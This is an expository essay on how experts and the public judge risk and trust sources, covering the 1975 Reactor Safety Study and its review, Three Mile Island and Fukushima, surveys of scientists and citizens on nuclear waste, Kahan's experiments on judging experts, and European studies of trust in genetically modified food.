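| Hurricane | Once in 5 years | Once in 25 years |
| Earthquake | Once in 20 years | Once in 50 years |
| Fire | Once in 7 years | Once in 200 years |
| Aircraft crash | Once in 2 years | Once in 2,000 years |
| Meteorite | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 1,000,000 years |
| Accident at one of 100 reactors | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 1,000,000 years |

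According to the notes to the summary's graphs, the probabilities for nuclear accidents might be wrong by a factor of five in either direction, and the numbers of deaths by a factor of four. The team based its figures for hurricanes and aircraft crashes on counts of past events, but calculated the reactor figures for accidents that had never happened.

The graphs also left out later deaths from cancer because, according to a footnote, comparable figures didn't exist for other kinds of accident. The omission made a large difference for the worst accident in the study, which had a probability of about one in a billion. The summary lists 3,300 early deaths for that accident, but *All About Meltdowns*, by the nuclear critic Edwards, also lists the study's estimate of 45,000 fatal cancers over 50 years. The summary did discuss cancer a few pages later, but as a small yearly increase over the normal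 rate.

### Objections to the source and to the method

Many opponents of nuclear power distrusted the study because of who had made it. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), an NRC history, reports that they commonly believed the study had been intended to favour the industry. Congress had abolished the AEC in 1974 because its role in promoting nuclear power conflicted with its role in regulating it, but the new NRC inherited the study in draft. The team had worked mainly at AEC headquarters, although only about ten of its 60 members were AEC employees.

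The study's timing also looked suspicious because Congress was about to decide whether to extend the Price-Anderson Act, which limits the industry's liability for accidents. NRC commissioner Victor Gilinsky later said that the publication schedule was tied to that deadline. These are reasons to trust a source less, but they don't identify an error in the calculation.

Other objections concerned the calculation. The most common were about whether the study had included every important way an accident could happen, and how it treated single events that could disable several systems at once. In March 1975, seven months before the final report, a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama burned for seven hours and affected more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety. It damaged many systems that were supposed to back each other up. The study team added an estimate for such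 a fire to an appendix, but still concluded that fires contributed little to the total risk.

Congressman Morris Udall objected to how the study presented its results. In 1977 he told the NRC that many people thought the study gave a misleading impression of certainty, and asked for an independent group to write a new summary. The NRC instead appointed seven experts to review the whole study.

### The Lewis review

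The physicist Harold Lewis chaired the group, which included both critics of the study, such as Frank von Hippel, and defenders of it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, endorsed the method and rejected the claim that fault trees and event trees were fundamentally flawed. They said that the study had made work on reactor safety more rational and had identified many of the ways an accident could develop. They recommended that the NRC use the method more widely wherever it had enough data.

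They said that they couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, because they had found errors in both directions that they couldn't weigh against each other. The study had probably made accidents look too unlikely by handling common-cause failures badly and perhaps by missing some accidents altogether. It had also made them look too likely by using cautious regulatory assumptions and by ignoring operators' ability to improvise, as they had during the Browns Ferry fire.

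The group was sure, however, that the study's error bounds were "greatly understated". The reasons included thin data, poor statistics and the difficulty of quantifying failures with a common cause. The group couldn't say how much wider the bounds should be. In an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that Rasmussen's findings might be right but that there was no way to measure whether they were.

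Operating experience couldn't show whether the study's estimate was right either. The largest American reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a meltdown, which ruled out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one in 100 per year, or 200 times the study's figure. In an added note, von Hippel doubted that the method could give high confidence in a probability well below that limit.

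Lewis and colleagues criticized the executive summary most harshly. They called it a poor description of the report and said it understated both the consequences of accidents and how uncertain their probabilities were. They also criticized the study's own peer review and found the main report so obscure that outsiders could hardly check it. They wrote that part of the NRC's staff had developed something like a "siege mentality" towards critics.

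The nuclear industry conceded part of this in its reply. A contractor's report, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, compared the review with earlier ones by the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for electricity companies. It claimed that the study had most likely overstated the average risk by a factor of 12, but also that the study's error bars were too small by a factor of 13. The second claim is more convincing because it went against the industry's interest.

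### How the commissioners decided what to endorse

The NRC had endorsed the study once before, after very little checking. In the autumn of 1975, a few staff members spent two weeks reviewing the final report when it was almost ready for the printer. They concluded that the team had applied its methods correctly, although they had no copy of the executive summary and no details of the model used to estimate harm to the public. The review came up when four commissioners met on 14 December 1978 to discuss their response to Lewis. According to an unofficial transcript, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Briefing on Use of WASH-1400 by NRC Staff* (1978), Commissioner John Ahearne remarked that the Commission's original policy statement had closely matched the staff review.

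The staff had drafted a new statement but couldn't agree on what Lewis's group had said. A staff member named Bunch told the commissioners that people seemed to find their existing opinions of the study in the review. The review was supposed to settle the argument, but prior beliefs affected how people read it, as they had affected how people judged the study.

The main disagreement was over whether the study's numbers were still usable. The written review had criticized the NRC for ignoring the study's findings about the relative importance of different accidents. That criticism implied that the comparisons were meaningful, but Lewis had since told the commissioners that he was moving away from this view. If the estimate for one kind of accident might be wrong by a factor of 100, he said, he didn't see how anyone could compare it with the estimate for another.

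Chairman Joseph Hendrie argued that the group's agreed text should count for more than one member's spoken remarks. Commissioner Peter Bradford replied that the other members had sat beside Lewis when he spoke, and that only one had expressed any doubt. Gilinsky suggested putting the question to the group, and Ahearne proposed polling its members. Levine, by then the NRC's head of research, thought one of the written recommendations nearly answered the question and allowed some use of the numbers. Ahearne thought the recommendation was about future uses of the method and did not support the existing figures.

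Ahearne also noticed that the draft criticized what the NRC had said about the executive summary but not the summary itself. Bunch explained that the study group had written the summary, not the AEC or the NRC. Ahearne asked whether any of the group's members had worked for either agency, and Bunch admitted that some had been on loan from them. The meeting ended without a decision.

The commissioners spent the morning interpreting the reviewers' words, and nobody tried to recalculate a probability. This was reasonable, since the reviewers had spent a year on the study and included both supporters and critics of it. Agreement among such people is much better evidence than another opinion from the study's staff or its long-standing opponents.

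In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its support for the executive summary and said that it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. It still told NRC staff to use parts of the study where the data were good enough, and it supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment. A staff report in *TMI-2 Reports Summary*, from the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, quotes the statement at length. The NRC's position was closer to what the group had written than to Lewis's later opinion, but newspapers reported that the agency had disowned the study. Tom Murley, who later directed the NRC's reactor regulation, recalled in the agency's *The Reactor Safety Study* that the decision had a "chilling effect" on the staff.

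### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, two months after the withdrawal, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The pumps that normally removed heat from the reactor stopped, and the backup pumps failed to deliver water because of a maintenance error. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure but stuck open and let cooling water escape. The valve appeared closed on the control panel, and the operators misjudged the situation and turned off the emergency cooling.

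Rasmussen's team had concluded that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed more to the risk of a meltdown than the sudden break of a large pipe, which had been regulators' main concern. The team had discussed a relief valve that failed to close, warned that operators might have to act to prevent a meltdown, and expected most meltdowns to do little harm outside the plant. The accident supported all of these findings. However, the team had not identified the exact sequence, in which operators switched off pumps they needed, and it had studied a reactor of a different design.

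The NRC had possessed these findings for more than three years. Lewis's group had complained that the agency wasn't acting on them, and the staff of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island later made the same criticism. The staff cited testimony from Robert Budnitz, a member of Lewis's group who later worked for the NRC, that the agency had taken the study as confirmation that it was regulating well. It had accepted the overall conclusion, which agreed with what it already thought, and largely ignored the details that didn't fit its views.

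The accident gave weaker support to the study's numbers. The staff report calculated that an accident by then had a 13% chance on the study's best estimates, and concluded that the event fell within the study's predictions. That figure presumably covers more than meltdowns, because a rate of one in 20,000 per reactor-year gives only a 2% chance of a meltdown in 400 reactor-years, roughly the American total at the time. If the true rate had been one in 1,000, the chance would have been 33%. A meltdown by then was therefore about 17 times as likely at the higher rate, which is evidence for that rate over the lower one, though weaker evidence if a partial meltdown only half counts.

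Three Mile Island therefore restored confidence in the method but gave people a reason to doubt its best-known result. These reactions were consistent because an analyst can correctly identify the most likely accidents and still misjudge how often they happen. Official inquiries called for more risk assessment, and by 1982 the NRC's chairman was describing it as important in licensing, writing new requirements and choosing what to inspect.

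The NRC also began to use evidence it could gather without waiting for meltdowns. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* describes a 1982 report for the agency that screened 19,400 reports of incidents at American reactors between 1969 and 1979 and found 52 incidents that had significantly raised the risk of core damage. Three Mile Island ranked first and the Browns Ferry fire second. Fire was one of the dangers that Rasmussen's team had considered negligible but Lewis's group had not.

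The NRC had the study's successor reviewed more carefully. It published a draft in 1987, changed it substantially after criticism, and put a second version through two peer reviews before issuing the final report in 1990. That report covered five plants and found them somewhat safer than the 1975 study had suggested.

### Fukushima and the use of risk figures now

In March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake caused a tsunami that cut off the emergency power for cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. If each reactor had a one in 20,000 chance of melting down in a given year, and they failed independently, all three would melt down in the same year about once in 8 trillion years. That calculation did not apply because the three failures had a common cause, like the two pump failures caused by the careless technician.

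The sociologist John Downer argued in *Disowning Fukushima* (2014) that confidence in reactor risk calculations survived the Fukushima accident because experts explained the accident in ways that kept it from discrediting the calculations. Some said that the calculations had not failed because the tsunami was larger than anything the plant was designed to withstand. Others said that the accident had little bearing on plants with different designs or stricter regulators, that people had broken safety rules, or that engineers had since corrected the faults. Each explanation may be true, but if one of them is available after every accident, no accident will count as evidence against the calculations.

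Risk analysts usually reply that an assessment applies only to the plants and hazards it covers. They argue that if nobody properly assessed the danger of a large tsunami at Fukushima, the meltdowns show that the work was incomplete and that a fuller assessment is needed. Bartel notes that in its 1990 report the NRC had analysed accidents caused by earthquakes and floods. In a 2015 talk, four years after Fukushima, Budnitz went further, saying that the 1975 study had missed no important accident sequence and that its frequencies were "more or less right".

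The strength of this argument depends on how broadly one describes an accident. The 1975 study covered a small leak made worse by human error, but not operators who switched off the pumps. If the descriptions are broad enough, almost any accident will resemble something on the list. Analysts could answer Downer better by stating in advance which accidents, and how many, would make them raise their estimates. Assessments outside Japan are also incomplete. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) objects that American assessments assume plants always comply with safety requirements, although inspectors and operators report more than a thousand violations a year.

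American regulators now use risk assessment to complement older rules that require plants to withstand specified accidents and to have several layers of protection. The NRC's 1995 policy calls for this wherever the data and methods are good enough. Under guidance first issued in 1998, a plant's owner can use risk assessment to support a request to change the plant's licence. Since 2004 the NRC has had separate guidance on judging whether an assessment is good enough for this. Owners also use risk assessment to plan fire protection. A 2012 proposal for a formal framework based on managing risk had led to no policy change by 2016.

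Many of these decisions depend more on a comparison, such as the risk at one plant before and after a change, than on the total risk. In the 1978 meeting, Hendrie pointed out that when analysts compare two valve arrangements using the same data and method, much of the error affects both results and cancels out. Ahearne, who had resisted most uses of the study's numbers that morning, agreed that uncertainty was much less of a problem in such comparisons.

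## Nuclear waste and who counts as an expert

People who argue about nuclear waste often disagree about who counts as an expert. The NRC's commissioners all accepted in 1978 that their reviewers were experts, even though they disagreed about what the reviewers had said. Nuclear waste stays dangerous for thousands of years, and the usual proposal is to bury it deep underground, so nobody can check a forecast of leaks by waiting. A minister therefore has to decide which scientists to rely on.

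### Scientists' views by field and employer

In *Politics and Scientific Expertise* (1993), Barke and Jenkins-Smith compared the views of 1,011 scientists and engineers. Life scientists tended to see more risk in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. They also saw more environmental risk in general and objected more strongly to imposing risks on people who had not consented. Whatever their field, scientists who worked for universities or for state and local governments tended to see more risk than those who worked for federal organizations or private research laboratories, or as business consultants.

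These differences were statistically significant, although in a sample this large even a small difference can be significant. Overall, the scientists disagreed widely. *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes* (Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues, 1991) reports on what is apparently the same survey, of members of a national scientific association in Colorado and New Mexico. Asked about permanent storage of the waste, 25% of the scientists saw "extreme" or "a lot of" risk, while 43% saw slight risk or none.

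The pattern could arise without bias. Life scientists know more about what radiation does to living tissue and engineers know more about containing it, so each group may be judging the part it understands. Employers may influence what their scientists think, but worried scientists may also avoid jobs in the nuclear industry, and people who handle waste may know things that others don't. A single survey can't separate these explanations. Whatever the reason, an official who appoints an advisory panel partly determines its answer by choosing which employers its members come from.

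Politics seems to have mattered less. Rothman and Lichter (1987), in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*, proposed that some elite groups worried about new technologies partly as a substitute for criticizing American society on ideological grounds. Jenkins-Smith's team found that ideology was an important predictor of perceived risk among state legislators but not among scientists. The essay *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* argues that worldviews do influence scientists, particularly at the limits of their expertise. Most scientists are near those limits when they assess nuclear waste, because few specialize in both geology and cancer.

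### Whom each group trusted

The team put similar questions to 98 legislators, 821 members of business associations, 947 members of the Sierra Club (an environmental group) and 1,098 members of the public in the same two states. Respondents imagined that the country had just made a controversial decision about chemical and nuclear waste, and rated how much they would trust statements from various sources on a scale from 1 to 10.

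| Source | Public | Scientists | Sierra Club | Business | Legislators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University scientists | 6.7 | 7.5 | 7.1 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| National laboratory scientists | 5.8 | 7.3 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 5.8 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Environmental groups | 6.0 | 5.1 | 7.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| Department of Energy | 4.9 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
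| Nuclear power plants | 3.9 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 |

Sandia National Laboratories, which paid for the survey, had an interest in how people rated national laboratory scientists. But Sandia belonged to the Department of Energy, which gained little from the finding that the public grouped the department with nuclear plants and chemical companies.

Some of these ratings clearly reflect whether people agree with the group they are rating. Among the public, people who thought the world was on the brink of environmental disaster gave higher marks to environmental groups and lower marks to nuclear plants, the Department of Energy and the national laboratories. The pattern is even plainer in opinions of the press. Newspapers overstated environmental risks according to 69% of the business members but only 17.5% of the Sierra Club members, who were more likely to say that newspapers understated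 them. The two groups lived in the same states and presumably read many of the same papers, but readers judge coverage against their own view of how great the danger is.

But agreement can't explain everything in the table. Business members trusted nuclear plants no more than they trusted environmental groups, so they too seem to have been wary of a source with a commercial interest. All five groups ranked university scientists first or second for trust. Among the public, trust in university scientists had no detectable connection with how risky people thought nuclear waste was, whereas trust in nuclear plants, environmental groups and national laboratories did. That may be because people did not associate universities with either side. The connections were weak, and Jenkins-Smith and colleagues caution that trust and perceived risk might both come from something else, such as ideology.

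Distrust can also come from a source's record. *Perceived risk, trust, and the politics of nuclear waste* (Slovic, Flynn and Layman, 1991) attributes part of the public's deep distrust to the mishandling of radioactive waste at the country's military weapons facilities. The survey can't distinguish respondents who gave the Department of Energy a 3 because of that mishandling from those who gave it a 3 because it said burial was safe.

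The survey's measure of knowledge has a similar weakness. The correct answer to all three of its questions about radiation was the more reassuring one (that the body can repair radiation damage, for example), so an unworried person would have done better than a worried person if both guessed. Scientists answered an average of 2.3 questions correctly, compared with 0.9 for the public, and in every group people who scored higher saw less risk. These results are therefore a weaker reason to prefer the scientists' opinion than they appear.

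Two questions asked about a source that the respondent considered neutral, to remove differences in trust. Among the public, 70% said they would be likely to change their minds if this source reported that the risks of nuclear waste were greater than they had believed, but only 53% said so if it reported that the risks were smaller. Jenkins-Smith and colleagues called this a "risk ratchet" and found it in all five groups, though it was small among scientists, business members and legislators. Vivalt and Coville found the opposite tendency, a preference for good news, in development officials. However, people were only predicting their own behaviour, and one scientist wrote in the margin that he deliberately leaned towards alarming news because underestimating a risk does more harm than overestimating it. That is a reason to act cautiously, but it doesn't make the alarming report more likely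 to be true.

### Expected positions and independence from funders

In *The role of risk perception and technical information in scientific debates*, Jenkins-Smith and Silva (1998) studied how people use what they know about a scientist's employer. They interviewed 1,800 randomly selected people, 1,200 in New Mexico and 600 across the country, about storing radioactive waste. Respondents made reasonable estimates of what scientists from environmental groups, government agencies and the nuclear industry would say about the risks. When judging whether a scientific claim was credible, they put great emphasis on whether the scientists were independent of the research's funders. The positions they expected scientists to take also substantially affected how much weight they gave to what the scientists said.

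This is sensible in the source model, where a warning from an industry scientist counts for more than one from an equally trusted campaigner. The public's expectations also had some basis in fact, since Barke and Jenkins-Smith had found that scientists' views varied with their employers.

A scientist whose conclusions are predictable may still be unbiased. A geologist who has studied a site for ten years and found it safe will say so every time, but so will a colleague who wants to keep a research grant, so predictability doesn't help listeners tell them apart. Asking who pays each scientist helps, but much of the detailed work on nuclear waste comes from people whose employers produce the waste or are responsible for storing it. Listeners who accept only independent scientists may therefore dismiss some of the best-informed ones.

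### Kahan's invented professors

In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), the legal scholar Dan Kahan, with Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman, directly tested whether people judge someone's expertise by that person's conclusions. They asked about 1,500 American adults to imagine a friend who was undecided about an issue, planned to read a book on it and wanted to know whether the author seemed a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert.

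Each fictional author had a doctorate from one leading university, was a professor at another and belonged to the National Academy of Sciences. One wrote about nuclear waste, one about climate change and one about laws that let people carry concealed handguns. Participants also saw a short passage from each book. Half of them, chosen at random, read that deep burial of nuclear waste was safe, and the other half read that it was dangerous. The author's photograph and career were the same in both versions.

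Kahan's team measured participants' cultural outlook by their agreement with two sets of statements. One set was about whether society should have clear ranks and authority or more equality, and the other was about whether individuals should look after themselves or the community should look after them. The team mainly compared *hierarchical individualists*, who favour authority and self-reliance, with *egalitarian communitarians*, who favour equality and collective responsibility. They expected egalitarian communitarians to take environmental dangers seriously and hierarchical individualists to doubt them, because accepting that the dangers were real would justify restrictions on business.

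The author's position mattered much more on climate change than on nuclear waste. When he said the climate risk was high, hierarchical individualists were more than 70 percentage points less likely than egalitarian communitarians to call him an expert. When he said the risk was still uncertain, egalitarian communitarians were more than 50 points less likely than hierarchical individualists to do so. On nuclear waste the gaps went the same way but were roughly 20 to 30 points. Many people on each side were evidently willing to call a nuclear engineer an expert when he disagreed with them.

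In this experiment, at least, participants can't have started with an opinion of the professor. They had never heard of him, and his credentials were the same in both versions, so the difference in their ratings must come from what he concluded. Judging experts by their conclusions also helps to explain a second result from the same research, that the two groups held different beliefs about what most scientists think. If people count only the scientists they regard as real experts, both groups can find that most experts agree with them.

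### Motivated reasoning or prior belief

Kahan and his colleagues concluded that people credit experts whose views suit their group. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that experiments of this general kind usually can't establish this. The experimenter describes identical methods or credentials, switches the conclusion and attributes any difference in ratings to political motivation. That inference is valid only if the switch affects ratings solely through motivation. But changing the professor's answer from "safe" to "dangerous" changes both whether it suits a participant's group and whether it matches what they already thought. Notes to an interview with Tappin, *how does your identity influence what you believe*, likewise suggest that "plain old boring prior beliefs" may be enough to explain the results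 of experiments on cultural cognition.

Koehler's agreement effect has the same ambiguity, and the source model shows how much of the effect prior belief could explain. Suppose that two participants read the professor's credentials and both put the chance that he is reliable at 80%. An unreliable professor would be equally likely to say "safe" or "dangerous". Before hearing his view, one participant puts the chance that burial is safe at 70% and the other puts it at 30%. The professor then says that it is safe.

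| Participant | Trust before | Trust after | Belief that burial is safe, before | Belief after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confident | 80% | 85% | 70% | 95% |
| Doubtful | 80% | 71% | 30% | 79% |

The two participants in this example disagree about the professor even though neither has any motive. If both require at least 75% trust before calling someone an expert, the confident participant says yes and the doubtful one says no. A modest difference in trust can therefore produce a large gap in the share of people who answer yes, which can easily explain gaps of 20 or 30 points on nuclear waste. The gaps on climate change would require stronger prior beliefs, which many Americans had.

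Kahan's best reply is that prior beliefs may themselves come from group loyalty. In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm*, he describes people as having ties to groups whose members share important values, and he treats political outlook as a rough indicator of those ties. If loyalty to the group produces both a person's prior belief and the weight they give to new evidence, the two will be correlated even though neither causes the other. Controlling for prior belief would then hide the effect of loyalty. Kahan also holds that people should judge how strongly evidence supports a claim without consulting their own position on it. Motivated reasoners, he says, adjust that judgment, the likelihood ratio, to reach the answer their group prefers.

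He is right about the likelihood ratio, which in the source model depends on the source's reliability and leanings, not the listener's prior. But his experiment instead measured what participants thought of the professor *after* they knew the professor's conclusion, and that opinion should depend on their prior. The better test is how far their belief about nuclear waste moved. In the example, the doubtful participant thinks less of the professor than before but is still largely persuaded, going from 30% to 79%. A real participant who lowered their opinion of the professor and stayed at 30% would be much harder to defend.

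Such a participant might still have no political motive. They could be counting the same surprise twice, or have had a low opinion of professors from the start. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to record trust and belief before the professor gives his view, and belief again afterwards. It would also have to vary what participants want separately from what they expect.

An experimenter could use money to vary what participants hope to hear. The experimenter might promise half of them, chosen at random, a bonus if an independent panel later finds a waste site safe, and promise the other half the same bonus if it finds the site unsafe. Because of the random choice, the two halves would start with the same beliefs on average, so any difference in how they treated the professor would come from what they hoped to hear. If the bonus had no effect, however, Kahan could fairly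 object that a few dollars are nothing like loyalty to friends and neighbours.

Loyalty itself is harder to vary. An experimenter could choose an obscure technical question and tell some participants that their political side had endorsed one answer. But Tappin and colleagues criticize this design too, because an endorsement provides information as well as motivation. People who think their side is usually right will treat its endorsement as evidence for that answer. The experimenter could remove that information by saying the side had picked its answer by coin toss, but then few participants would feel any loyalty to the answer.

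## Genetically modified crops and food in Europe

People who trust the regulators of genetically modified food tend to see less risk in it and are more willing to accept it. Some advisers therefore proposed having trusted sources explain the risks accurately, to reduce public opposition. This can work only if trust leads people to accept the food. If people trust regulators because they already accept the food, a trusted body that endorses it may persuade few opponents and also lose their trust.

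### Two explanations for one correlation

*Trust in risk regulation* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2005) used three sets of British survey data to compare two explanations of how trust, perceived risk and acceptance of GM food are related. In the *causal chain* account, people who trust the regulators conclude that the risk is small and therefore accept the food. In the *associationist* account, people's answers about trust, risk and acceptance all express their general attitude to GM food. Eiser, Miles and Frewer (2002) had discussed the associationist account earlier, in *Trust, perceived risk and attitudes toward food technologies*.

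Both accounts predict that the three answers will be correlated, but a *partial correlation* can help to decide between them. It measures how closely two answers are related among people who gave the same third answer. For trust *T*, perceived risk *R* and acceptance *A*, the partial correlation between trust and perceived risk is

$$r_{TR\cdot A}=\frac{r_{TR}-r_{TA}\,r_{RA}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{TA}^2)(1-r_{RA}^2)}}$$

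In the causal chain, trust affects acceptance only through perceived risk, so it should not predict acceptance among people who see the same amount of risk. In the associationist account, trust and perceived risk are related only because both express acceptance, so trust should not predict perceived risk among people who accept the food equally.

A hypothetical survey would fit the associationist account if it found correlations of −0.3 between trust and perceived risk, 0.5 between trust and acceptance, and −0.6 between perceived risk and acceptance. Holding acceptance constant would reduce the correlation between trust and perceived risk to zero, because 0.5 × −0.6 is −0.3. Holding perceived risk constant would still leave a correlation of 0.42 between trust and acceptance.

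The real data favoured it too. Poortinga and Pidgeon concluded that trust was an expression of how acceptable people found GM food, rather than a cause of its acceptability. They also found that *affect*, a general feeling of liking or disliking something, accounted for much of what trust, acceptability, perceived risk and perceived benefit had in common.

However, this method can only count against a chain in which perceived risk is the middle link. Suppose that trust in the regulators leads people to approve of GM food, and they then judge it safe because they approve of it. Trust would influence perceived risk only through acceptance, so holding acceptance constant would again remove the correlation between trust and perceived risk. The partial correlations would be the same as in the associationist account, although trust would now be the cause. Also, if a survey measures acceptance more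 accurately than perceived risk, holding acceptance constant will remove more of any correlation, whatever caused it.

Rousselière and Rousselière (2009) warn, in a study of European survey data, that people may also form all three opinions at the same time. Siegrist (2021) reviewed the wider literature in *Trust and Risk Perception* and concluded that most of it relies on surveys, which provide little evidence about causes. He also found that the importance of trust varies by hazard and by group.

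Other research on GM food mostly gives trust a small role. In *A critical account of the relationship between institutional trust, risk perception*, Boecker and Nocella found support for the associationist account in Italian and German surveys. They also point out that trust matters only to people who already see a risk. *Why Rational Argument Fails* (Mallinson 2018) found that trust in institutions had only a minor influence on acceptance. *A differentiated account of the role of trust in consumers' acceptance* (Boecker 2008) found that, in 60 German interviews, people likely to accept GM food brought up trust less often than people likely to reject it. Distrust may be why opponents reject the food, or it may be an easy justification for a dislike they already had.

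Averages can also hide differences between groups. Using British surveys from 2002 and 2003, Taylor-Gooby found in *Social Divisions of Trust* that scepticism was associated with lower trust among more privileged people but higher trust among working-class and less educated people.

### Leaflets about beer and yoghurt

An experiment can go further than a survey by changing the source of a message while keeping the words the same. *Trust in sources of information about genetically modified food risks* (Hunt and Frewer, 2001) gave some reason to expect the source to matter. It found that British people's trust in a source depended partly on its vested interest and its knowledge, and that its name alone could create expectations.

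Frewer, Scholderer and Bredahl (2003), in *Communicating about the Risks and Benefits of Genetically Modified Foods*, tested 1,405 shoppers in Denmark, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom. The shoppers gave their opinion of gene technology in food production, then looked at four beers or four yoghurts, one of which was labelled as made using genetic modification. Most also read either a brochure with arguments for and against GM food or a leaflet about the GM product. The material named as its source either the European Commission or one of two invented bodies, a European association of industry and a European association of consumers. Afterwards the shoppers rated the risks and benefits of GM food and the expertise and trustworthiness of the source.

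The shoppers' prior attitudes predicted their ratings of the source better than the source's identity did. Scholderer (2004), in *Consumer Attitudes towards Genetically Modified Foods in Europe*, re-analysed the data and reported that prior attitude explained 7% of the variation in ratings of expertise and 10% in ratings of trustworthiness, while the source explained 4% and 6%. His figures for the four countries don't quite match these averages, and suggest about 6% for prior attitude on both measures and 3 to 4% for the source. Prior attitude still explains more than the source does, but something else explains most of the variation.

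Scholderer also concluded that a trusted body would damage its own credibility by promoting the benefits of GM food, and advised consumer organizations not to try. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the shoppers rated their source only once, after reading the material, and the control group rated no source. Someone who disliked GM food might have distrusted the European Commission before opening the brochure. Collins and colleagues measured trust before and after a claim, so their experiments are better evidence that a message can lower trust, although the size of the effect differed between their two studies.

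The experiment may also have understated the influence of prior attitudes. The interviewers excluded anyone who gave gene technology the lowest rating on all three opening questions, so the sample had none of its strongest opponents.

None of the material had a clear effect on people's attitudes to GM food, and Scholderer says that no earlier study had changed them either. This is less surprising under the source model, because a brochure that presents both sides gives readers little reason to change their attitude in either direction, and readers would expect an industry association to praise its products whether or not they were safe. The product leaflets described things like fat content and price but gave no estimate of risk. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how attitudes affect trust than of whether a trusted body could change people's minds about a danger.

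### Bad news and welcome news

Researchers had often found that people trust a warning more than a reassurance. In *Trust in Risky Messages*, White, Pahl and colleagues (2003) suspected that this was partly because people already disliked the things they were asked about, and tested the idea with food additives.

White and colleagues' first experiment, with 235 people, tested whether people might trust warnings more simply because they prefer definite findings. Warnings usually report a definite effect, while reassurances usually report that scientists found nothing, so the experiment varied whether the news was good or bad separately from whether the finding was definite. People still trusted warnings more on average, but only those who already had a negative attitude distrusted the positive messages. The second experiment, with 252 people, included messages about a vitamin, an additive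 that people liked. Participants had more confidence in whichever message was closer to their existing attitude, whether the news was good or bad.

This may explain part of the "risk ratchet" in the nuclear waste survey, in which more people expected to change their minds after alarming news than after reassuring news. Those respondents may already have been worried. White and colleagues also found that positive messages had a larger effect than negative ones on how risky people thought an additive was, so the messages people trust most evidently don't always change their beliefs most.

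### Messages that admit uncertainty

A scientific adviser might hope to win over sceptics by admitting what is uncertain. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) tested this in two American experiments, reported in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*. In the first, 601 people read either that COVID-19 vaccines were linked to a type of facial paralysis or that they were not. In the second, 1,001 people read either that hurricanes had become more frequent in the United States since 1900 or that they had not. Half the messages in each experiment also said that the evidence was uncertain and explained why.

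Admitting uncertainty made trust depend much less on whether the message matched what people already thought. It raised trust among people whose beliefs the evidence contradicted and lowered trust among people whose beliefs the evidence supported. The table shows how many standard deviations trust rose when the fit between belief and evidence improved by one standard deviation.

| | No uncertainty stated | Uncertainty stated |
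| --- | --- | --- |
| Vaccines: trust in the information | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Vaccines: trust in the source | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Hurricanes: trust in the information | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Hurricanes: trust in the source | 0.46 | 0.05 |

As with the two ministers, this needn't involve any bias. "Probably no link" is less surprising than "no link" to someone who thinks vaccines are dangerous, and weaker confirmation for someone who thinks they are safe.

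The effects on belief were smaller and did not match the effects on trust. People who thought vaccines were safe were more likely to believe in a link after reading that the evidence against it was uncertain, even though they trusted that message less. They seem to have taken in the uncertainty despite disliking the message.

In a British study of nuclear power, *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, some participants read a one-sided message in favour of nuclear power stations. Others read a balanced message that described risks as well as benefits and disclosed how good the evidence was. Participants trusted the balanced message more, particularly if they had started out neutral or opposed, but the one-sided message produced significantly stronger support for nuclear power. A government that wants people to judge the evidence well should therefore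 prefer the balanced message, though one that only wants new power stations has a reason to use the one-sided message. In a parallel experiment on COVID-19 vaccines, participants trusted the two kinds of message about equally overall, and their intentions to get vaccinated did not differ.

### National bans on MON810 maize

European governments had much better access to scientific advice than these shoppers and survey respondents, but disagreed about GM crops for years. Much of the dispute concerned MON810, a maize made by the American company Monsanto. A bacterial gene makes the plant poisonous to the European corn borer, a moth whose caterpillars tunnel through maize stems. The European Union approved MON810 for cultivation in 1998.

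EU law allowed a member state to suspend an approved crop if new evidence suggested it was dangerous. Austria banned the cultivation of MON810 maize in 1999, and countries including Hungary, Greece, France, Luxembourg and Germany followed over the next ten years. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on such risks, repeatedly examined the evidence that governments submitted and found nothing that justified a ban. In 2009 it concluded that MON810 was as safe as ordinary maize for people and animals and was unlikely to harm the environment. That March, the European Commission asked the member states to make Austria and Hungary lift their bans, but 22 of the 27 governments voted against. Most of them had no ban of their own, so some may have accepted EFSA's estimate but thought each country should decide for itself.

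When Germany announced its ban in April 2009, it cited laboratory research in which the toxin in MON810 had harmed ladybird larvae. The government's own committee on biological safety did not think the ban was scientifically justified. Another team later fed the toxin to larvae in a different way and found no harm, but the original researchers replied with experiments that found harm again. It was reasonable to investigate whether the toxin harms ladybirds, but a disputed laboratory result is weak evidence about what happens in a field.

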